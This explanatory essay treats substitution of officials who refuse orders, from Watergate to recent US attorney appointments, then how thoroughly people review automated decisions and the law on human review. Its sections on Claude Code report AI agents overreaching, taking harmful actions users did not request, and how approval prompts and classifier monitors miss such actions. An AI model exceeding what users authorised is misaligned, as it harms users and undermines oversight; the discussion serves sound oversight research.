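If a signer refuses, the person giving the order may only have to find another one. In October 1973, two officials refused President Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, but a third carried it out the same evening.

### Nixon's third choice

Archibald Cox was the special prosecutor for Watergate, a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters that the White House had tried to cover up. He had subpoenaed tapes of President Nixon's conversations and rejected a compromise under which a senator would check summaries of them, and Nixon decided to fire him. Under a Justice Department regulation, only the attorney general could fire Cox, and only for "extraordinary improprieties", so Nixon needed someone else to carry out his decision.

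On Saturday 20 October, Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate he would protect Cox's independence, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the solicitor general, was next in line. Bork believed the president was entitled to give the order, and he had made no promise to the Senate. He signed the letter dismissing Cox that night.

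The two refusals delayed the dismissal by a few hours, but they showed the public that the Justice Department's two most senior officials thought it was wrong. Congress received a great many protests, and members introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. Three days later he agreed to hand over the tapes. He also had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whom he could not remove without the agreement of a group of congressional leaders.

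In November a federal judge ruled that Bork had broken the regulation, but Cox didn't return to his job. The rules were more useful to his successor, Jaworski. When Jaworski demanded more tapes, Nixon argued that the courts had no authority to settle a dispute within the executive branch. The Supreme Court ruled in July 1974 that the regulation protecting Jaworski bound the president as long as it remained in force. Nixon gave up the tapes and resigned in August.

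The refusals mattered because other people acted on them. Nixon's opponents controlled both houses of Congress, and a president with a friendlier Congress might have got away with the dismissal.

### How many people does the principal have to ask?

Suppose each official would refuse an improper order with probability 0.9. If the law names one official who must sign, the principal succeeds with probability 0.1. If he can ask up to 20 officials in turn, he fails only when all 20 refuse, which has probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. He therefore finds a signer with probability of about 0.88.

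Requiring two signatures helps much less than it seems to when the principal can replace people who refuse. If each person independently complies with probability 0.1, both members of a fixed pair comply with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With 20 candidates, the principal finds two signers with probability 0.61. He fails only if nobody complies (0.12) or exactly one person does (20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.27).

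| Signatures needed | Fixed signers | Any of 20 candidates | Any of 20, but a third refusal ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Two | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The last column shows what happens if each refusal harms the principal, for example through a scandal or a lost week, and he can't withstand a third. Limiting the number of tries reduces the chance of finding a signer more than making officials braver does. With 20 candidates, each would have to refuse about 1,999 times in 2,000 to bring that chance down to 0.01. An AI delegate that could hire strangers online would have far more than 20 candidates.

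These figures assume that the candidates decide independently and are equally likely to refuse. If all 20 would give the same answer, the principal would succeed one time in ten whether he asked one or all of them. Dependence weakens a fixed pair of signers, as it does a pair of checkers, but it also makes substitution harder, because the principal can't find a replacement in a profession where everybody refuses the same orders.

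A principal who knows which official will comply will do better than the table suggests, because he can start with that one instead of choosing at random. Whether real officials refuse anything close to nine improper orders in ten is a separate question.

### The case against New York's mayor

In February 2025 more Justice Department officials refused an order than had refused Nixon's. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York City. Bove wrote in his memo that he had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He argued that the case came too close to an election and kept Adams from helping with immigration enforcement.

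Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney, refused and resigned. She wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help on immigration in exchange for a dismissal. The lawyers denied this. Bove moved the case to a public corruption unit in Washington, and its leaders resigned as well. He then told its remaining lawyers to find someone to sign the dismissal request. A veteran prosecutor agreed, reportedly to spare his younger colleagues. By then at least seven prosecutors had resigned.

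The veteran's reason for signing shows how the independence assumption can fail. Each refusal increased the pressure on those remaining, so a later candidate may have been more likely to comply than the first.

Prosecutors also need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, and the department couldn't replace the judge. The judge, Dale Ho, couldn't force it to continue the prosecution. But the department had asked to be allowed to bring the charges back later, which could have given it leverage over the mayor. In April Ho dismissed the case permanently, so the charges could not be brought back. He wrote that the arrangement looked like a bargain. The public resignations had given him the evidence for that view.

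The political cost was much lower than in 1973. In July the Senate confirmed Bove as a federal appeals judge.

### A new prosecutor in Virginia

The government wanted to start a prosecution in Virginia, where Erik Siebert was the interim US attorney for the eastern district. According to news reports, he had told senior officials that he doubted the cases against James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. President Donald Trump considered both of them enemies.

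Judge Cameron Currie describes what happened next in *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2025). On 19 September 2025 Trump told reporters that he wanted Siebert out, and Siebert resigned within hours. Trump wrote the next day, "No, I fired him". In the same post he urged Attorney General Pam Bondi to act against Comey and James, and praised Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never prosecuted a case. Bondi appointed Halligan on 22 September. Three days later Halligan went before a grand jury alone and obtained an indictment of Comey. She indicted James in October. Career prosecutors had advised against charging Comey, according to Law & Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*, and the deadline for charging him was close.

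In November Currie dismissed both indictments because Bondi had no power to appoint Halligan. The law allows an attorney general to fill a vacant US attorney's post for 120 days. After that, the district's judges may choose somebody to serve until the Senate confirms a permanent candidate. Siebert's 120 days had run out in May, and the judges had kept him on. The government argued that Bondi could make a new 120-day appointment at any time, as long as the Senate hadn't rejected the candidate. Currie replied that attorneys general could then keep renewing temporary appointments, and the judges would never get to choose. Congress had allowed unlimited interim appointments in 2006 but ended this the following year.

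Currie's ruling undid an act by a substitute, which the judge in Cox's case had not done, but it may be easy to circumvent. In a brief described in Law & Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine,' slams 'paperwork mistake' ends of Comey*, the government argued that Bondi had at worst cited the wrong statute, because she could have made Halligan a "special attorney" with power to bring the same cases. Currie refused to let Bondi do this retroactively. If an attorney general can make such an appointment in advance, she can still replace a reluctant prosecutor with a willing one.

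The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the government's appeal in September 2026 and had apparently not ruled by late November. *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* (Foretek, 2026) reports that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the appointment doomed the cases. One judge asked whether a "ne'er-do-well executive" could use the government's reading to appoint one interim prosecutor after another. The government's lawyer agreed that one could but said this administration had no incentive to, according to The Daily Beast's *Goon Grilled by Judges Over Trump’s Beauty Queen Prosecutor*.

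Elsewhere the administration has relied on a different law. When a US attorney leaves, the office's first assistant, who is second in command, normally takes over. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues (2026) ask the Supreme Court to decide whether this also applies to somebody who becomes first assistant after the post falls vacant. If it does, an attorney general can choose an acting US attorney by making that person first assistant. The Ninth Circuit ruled against this in a Nevada case. Law & Crime reports that the court said the department couldn't make Sigal Chattah acting US attorney just by firing the existing first assistant. Appeals courts have also ruled against the administration's choices in New Jersey and northern New York.

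The Supreme Court is now reviewing the Nevada case. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court temporarily pauses order disqualifying L.A.’s top federal prosecutor* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit has let Bill Essayli, whom a judge had disqualified, keep running the Los Angeles office in the meantime. A substitute can therefore do a lot of work before the courts decide whether he should have had the job.

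### Companies that change auditors

A few famous resignations can't show how often people who refuse are replaced. Auditing offers better data, because every listed company needs an outside auditor to sign an opinion on its accounts, and companies change auditors fairly often. Looking for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion is called opinion shopping.

Early studies found that companies often changed auditors after a bad opinion but usually received another bad one, which suggested that switching to get a better opinion didn't work. Clive Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, showed why this comparison could mislead. Suppose that, among 100 troubled companies, the present auditors would criticise the accounts of 80 and new auditors would criticise those of 70. If all 100 switch, most still get a bad opinion, but ten fewer do than if they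 had all kept their auditors.

Lennox therefore used British data to estimate which opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. He found that companies would have received bad opinions more often, so they did seem to shop successfully. This includes companies that kept a lenient auditor when a new one would probably have been stricter. His result depends on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor wrote, but a later study by Newton, Persellin, Wang and colleagues (2016) also found signs of shopping, in this case for opinions on American companies' internal controls, especially where auditors faced more competition.

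In the United States, a listed company can replace an auditor who refuses to sign, but regulators require it to report any change of auditor publicly within four business days, so investors can see it. The company has to state whether the auditor left or was dismissed, describe any recent disagreements, and say whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand on a disputed question. The old auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

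Chen, Peng, Xue and colleagues (2016) found that some companies in China obtained better audit opinions by keeping their audit firm but changing the partner who signed for it. A rule that requires companies to report only changes of firm would miss this kind of opinion shopping. A bank that reports every change of department but not every change of clerk would have the same gap.

### A minister's signature

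In many parliamentary states, an order from the monarch or president takes effect only if a minister also signs it, and that minister then answers to parliament for it. This is called ministerial countersignature. How much it restrains the head of state depends on who chooses the minister.

Germany's 1919 constitution required the chancellor or a minister to countersign all the president's orders, including military ones, but it let the president appoint and dismiss the chancellor. In May 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg withdrew his support from Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who resigned. His successor, Franz von Papen, had hardly any support in parliament, but his countersignature was just as valid. In July Papen countersigned a decree that removed the government of Prussia, the largest German state. Parliament could vote a chancellor out, but Hindenburg could dissolve parliament if the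 chancellor countersigned the order.

The 1949 constitution kept the countersignature but no longer let the president choose who signs. Parliament elects the chancellor and can remove him only by electing a successor, so the president can't replace a chancellor who refuses to sign. The change hasn't been seriously tested, since the presidency has also lost most of its power.

In 1990 King Baudouin, Belgium's head of state, refused to sign a law permitting abortion because it offended his conscience. The government declared him unable to reign, the ministers signed the law in his place, and parliament restored him to the throne within two days. Few people would say the king should have been able to block the law permanently.

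### Protecting the person who refuses

Fixed tenure is the most direct protection against being replaced, but it has to keep the person in the job at the moment they refuse. Maurene Comey was a career prosecutor in Manhattan until the Justice Department fired her in July 2025 without giving a reason. In October 2026, a judge found that the firing broke civil-service law and awarded her back pay up to the day in December when she accepted another job (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). By then, other people had been doing her work for 15 months.

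Limits on acting appointments reduce the number of candidates a principal can try, but they fail if he can fire everyone else's candidates. In July 2026 the 17 federal judges of western Washington unanimously named Roger Rogoff as US attorney, and Trump fired him within an hour. A judge from another district reinstated Rogoff in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge overturns Trump’s decision to fire court-appointed U.S. attorney in Seattle* (2026). He noted that the law lets a court's appointee serve until the vacancy is filled, and "does not say 'until the president fires the person selected.'" The government said it would appeal. If it wins, presidents will be able to keep rejecting the judges' choices, though they still won't be able to impose their own through the 120-day rule.

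With random assignment, the principal can't look for a willing person in advance. Courts draw grand jurors by lot, and the jurors proved harder to control than prosecutors. Halligan's grand jury rejected one of the three charges she proposed against Comey. After Currie's ruling, the department asked two more grand juries to indict James, and both declined. But the department was free to ask again. A random draw gives little protection if the principal can repeat it until he gets the answer he wants, so the rule also needs a limit on the number of draws.

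A person who refuses can easily publish their reasons, even after losing the job. Sassoon's letter warned the next person in line and gave the judge information to consider. It would have been much less useful in a classified programme, where she could have gone to prison for publishing it.

Judicial review works best when a court can undo what the substitute did. A judge can throw out an indictment but can't recall a missile or, in most cases, recover money that has reached a thief, so protection against acts that can't be undone has to come beforehand.

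### Why principals need to replace people

Voters choose a president partly to change what the government does. If nobody could overrule or remove officials who disagreed with him, those unelected officials would decide which of his policies took effect. In the Los Angeles case, Judge Eric Tung wrote that disqualifying Essayli "interferes with the Executive Branch's choice of leadership" and would leave nobody to supervise the district's prosecutors. Strict limits will also bind later presidents. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Failed US Attorney Push to Haunt Future Administrations* (2025) explains that the New Jersey ruling makes it harder for any new president to fill important posts before the Senate confirms his nominees.

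Refusers can also be wrong. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage. She held elected office, so nobody could just fire her. A judge jailed her for contempt, and her deputies issued the licences. When signers can't be replaced, even rare mistakes add up. If each member of a fixed pair independently refuses 5% of proper orders by mistake, the pair blocks nearly 10% of them.

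In 1978, after Watergate, the US Congress passed a law creating independent counsels, prosecutors whom the attorney general could remove only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1988. Over the next decade, both parties came to think that some of these prosecutors had pursued their targets for too long with nobody to restrain them, and Congress let the law expire in 1999.

These are good reasons to let a principal choose the people who carry out his policies. They are weaker when he replaces an official halfway through a case, and weakest when the case concerns him, as Cox's investigation did. A compromise would let him dismiss the official at once but delay the disputed act until somebody he didn't choose had approved the replacement. That delay would be tolerable for an indictment but not during a missile attack.

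### Replacing a supplier

Companies can refuse too, and a customer may find them harder to replace than a clerk. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first company to put frontier AI models on the department's classified networks. When the Pentagon demanded that it permit "all lawful use" of Claude, Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

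On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk in March, and that the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

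Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon replaced its supplier but still faced some of the same limits. The two companies' terms may differ in practice, though, because a limit that only refers to existing law disappears if the law changes.

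Anthropic says it was enforcing restrictions it had stated openly, out of concern about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't be able to decide which lawful operations its product will support. Restrictions that a company trains into a model could have a wider effect than a clerk's refusal to make one payment, because they could stop the model from working in an operation that nobody at the company has heard of.

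The Pentagon used two statutes, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the first, which requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that enforcing contract terms in good faith didn't qualify. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law concerns what a supplier does to its product, not why. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's models.

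Few companies can supply such models, which should make it harder to replace one that refuses. If four companies could do the work and each refused independently with probability 0.9, the Pentagon would find a willing one only about a third of the time. But the other suppliers have now seen that a company can lose all its Pentagon business for building a refusal into a model, even if a court accepts that the company meant well. That probably makes them less likely to refuse.

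## Do people check a machine's decisions or only approve them?

The prosecutors who refused orders had read them closely enough to object, but someone who approves a machine's decisions all day may hardly look at them. How closely people check varies widely. In one experiment, software testers let through 86% of dangerous commands, while in another, bank and personnel staff mostly ignored the machine's advice.

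### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A payments clerk makes a commission error if she pays a forged invoice because the software marked it genuine, and an omission error if she overlooks a duplicate payment because the software raised no alert.

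*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, which it treats as something like negligence, from a strong one. A clerk shows the weak form if she follows the software without opening a file that would have revealed a forgery, and the strong form if she sees the evidence and follows the software anyway.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping often occur together, but either can occur alone. A clerk may study an invoice and correctly suspect a problem, then drop the suspicion because of a machine's confident output. A manager may sign a colleague's letters without reading them, with no machine involved.

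A strict test of automation bias has to record a person's own judgement before they see the machine's advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, one recommended measure is how often wrong advice makes people abandon a correct answer. That measure can't detect people who never form their own judgement. Most of the evidence on approval prompts is therefore about dangers people missed, whatever the reason.

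### One dangerous command

Claude Code is an Anthropic product that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask for permission before most commands that could change something. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode a classifier, which is a separate AI model, approves or blocks actions instead of the user. The classifier should never allow certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the company. A user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

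Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

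The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. This difference suggests some dependence between the testers and the classifier, although the 5% is only six commands.

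Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's records of real use show a similar lack of resistance to permission prompts. Users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for upcoming work. By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from a command line had also written a rule to allow some commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

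### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain a decision it had already made. It did not report how often the classifier raised false alarms in the experiment, which matters because a classifier could score 100% by blocking everything. In ordinary work, according to the earlier article, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by Anthropic's staff.

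The testers were working in an environment built for the study and may have assumed, correctly, that no command could do any damage there. A developer with weeks of unsaved work might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know somebody is evaluating them, and these testers still missed most of the commands.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

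The classifier does less well on some real cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. Some of these actions came from sessions where the employee refused them, so the set includes dangers that a human caught. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

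Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those in auto mode may have been doing safer work.

In an independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve or refuse actions one by one each saw seven requests that went beyond what the agent should have done. They refused 60% of these, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers blocked.

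The two experiments used different tasks and different bad actions, so the gap could have many causes. One difference is how often bad actions came up. Someone who has just refused two requests out of five has good reason to read the sixth, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. But even people who often saw bad actions approved two out of every five overreaching actions.

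Many developers report approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. Careful code review offers little protection against harmful actions, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

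Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Some third factor, such as working under more pressure, seems more likely to explain it than hearing about problems does.

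### Professionals who ignored the machine

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals follow a machine's advice whether it is good or bad, as they would if automation bias were simply a human trait. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* covers 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

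The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest got them from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals who had an AI which kind it was.

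Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good.

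The professionals' willingness to ignore the AI didn't make them good overseers, because they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The AI's advice still affected their decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

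In other experiments, people followed biased advice much more closely. Norton's (2026) headline is *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants saw recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI system, then chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and details such as their names signalled their race. Participants therefore had little else on which to base their choices, and accepting the advice seemed to have no downside for them. By contrast, the Italian and German professionals could see real differences between applicants and had opinions about which differences mattered.

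Expertise doesn't always protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestion worked much like a nurse telling a colleague what dose to expect before the second check. A real system would probably be wrong less often, which would give doctors fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to doubt it.

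Differences in who was studied may partly explain these conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, who earn more by finishing quickly. All four that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence for the bias was also much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks. This is a good reason to expect Anthropic's figure of 13.6% to be too low for developers working on their own projects, although the bias can be large among experts too, as it was among the radiologists.

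Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, conclude that explaining a system's decisions often makes the system more acceptable to its users without making their own decisions more accurate. Getting people to put more effort into verification is a better remedy.

### When the work triples and the reviewers don't

Experiments last an hour or two, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

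The engineers roughly reached the target in ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
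| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Her approvals without comment roughly doubled and made up almost all of her extra work. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for serious review and to have approved any further pull requests without much scrutiny.

The share of pull requests that the company's engineers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but the total number of pull requests about tripled, so they commented on roughly two-thirds more than before. The number they did not comment on grew even faster.

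He and his colleagues looked for damage and found none. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. An approval without comments may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The same engineers commented slightly more on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size, which suggests they didn't trust the machine blindly. The main problem was the volume of changes they had to review.

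*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes in public AI research code, with a typical gap of eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few people who submit many AI-written changes may account for most of it.

### Signing by the thousand

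People approved documents without checking them long before they had AI agents to supervise. In many American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a house, and an employee must swear that she has personally checked the loan records. After the housing crash, lenders had far more cases than their employees had time to check. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 such documents a month, roughly one per working minute, without checking the details himself.

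When this practice, known as robo-signing, became a scandal in autumn 2010, GMAC and other large lenders suspended many foreclosures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, and accepted new standards for sworn documents. Regulators had sampled the files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. The signers had often described the debt correctly but falsely claimed to have checked it, so an audit that looked only for wrong outcomes would have passed most of their statements.

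In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna used software to flag mismatches between the tests doctors had ordered and the patients' diagnoses. A Cigna doctor had to sign each refusal to pay. Over two months in 2022 its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered routine, low-cost procedures that patients had already had, and that it sped up payment. Patients sued in California, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed.

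In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system used in the war in Gaza. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and they believed it was wrong about one time in ten. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check would not have caught a man marked by mistake.

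The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently under the army's rules and international law. It hasn't published records showing how long those examinations took.

### Why people argue with plans and wave commands through

Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as commands, partly because plans give them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of edited text as the most informative things users approve, and single commands as the least. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line previews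 of changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. Lack of information can't explain the results of Anthropic's experiment, though, because anyone who read the planted commands could see that they were dangerous.

The frequency of approval requests probably matters too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. But Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue within the session therefore explains only a small part of their failure, though they may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work.

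The evidence conflicts on whether people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they look harder when the task is important or the consequences are serious. But in Wu's survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Both findings are self-reported. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the research inconclusive on whether time pressure increases automation bias, although the reviewers at He's company behaved as if they had run out of time.

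The most convincing explanation for the gap in ordinary use is that plans more often contain something to object to. Once a developer has accepted a plan, most of the commands that carry it out will be fine. She may reject a plan because she wants a simpler design, which doesn't require her to watch for danger. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening are consistent with this. About 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

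Checking those commands carefully also takes a lot of time. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If she spends 30 seconds on each, she will spend more than eight hours checking prompts for every dangerous command she sees. Skipping the checks may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a lost afternoon. It is a bad choice when the rare command deletes her employer's customer records, and the prompts in the two cases look much the same.

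### What an approval rate can't show

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own that users are clicking by reflex, although Anthropic argues that it suggests many are. Suppose two developers each review 1,000 commands, five of them dangerous, and approve 970. One refuses four of the dangerous commands and 26 harmless ones she did not want. The other refuses 30 at random and will most likely catch none of the five. A perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous commands would have an approval rate of 99.5%, which would look even more like reflexive clicking.

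A low approval rate doesn't prove people are checking, either. The professionals in the European experiment rejected the machine's choice almost half the time and still let its bias affect their decisions.

Review time is better evidence than the refusal rate, at least at the extremes, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a slow approval may only mean that the approver took a break. The best evidence comes from planted errors, such as Anthropic's dangerous commands or the wrong ratings on the mammograms.

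## What does the law require of the human who approves an automated decision?

A growing number of laws require the person who approves an automated decision to have the authority to change it and to consider the facts behind it. Under these laws, it isn't enough to have someone sign each decision, as Cigna's doctors did when they signed every refusal to pay, even at 1.2 seconds each. Courts have had few chances to decide what counts as proof of compliance, and several of the newest rules don't apply until 2027.

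### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement.

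Three exceptions allow a company to decide by software alone: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can normally give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

Europe's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines, revised in 2018, that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. Under the guidelines, if an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision is still "solely" automated. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

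The guidelines therefore cover two of the four conditions for a useful second person: the power to stop the act and knowledge of what the act is. They don't deal with an employer who moves a reviewer to another job because she disagrees with the software too often.

Article 22 also protects only the people a decision is about. It wouldn't apply to the manufacturer's $40 million payment, because the supplier is a company, but it would apply if the same AI delegate dismissed one of the manufacturer's employees.

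### When the score is the decision

A German lender turned down a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after getting a poor report on her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

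The EU's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA then wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

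The ruling makes it much harder to satisfy the law by adding a human at the end of the process. If a loan officer nearly always does what a customer's score implies, the real decision was made when the score was produced.

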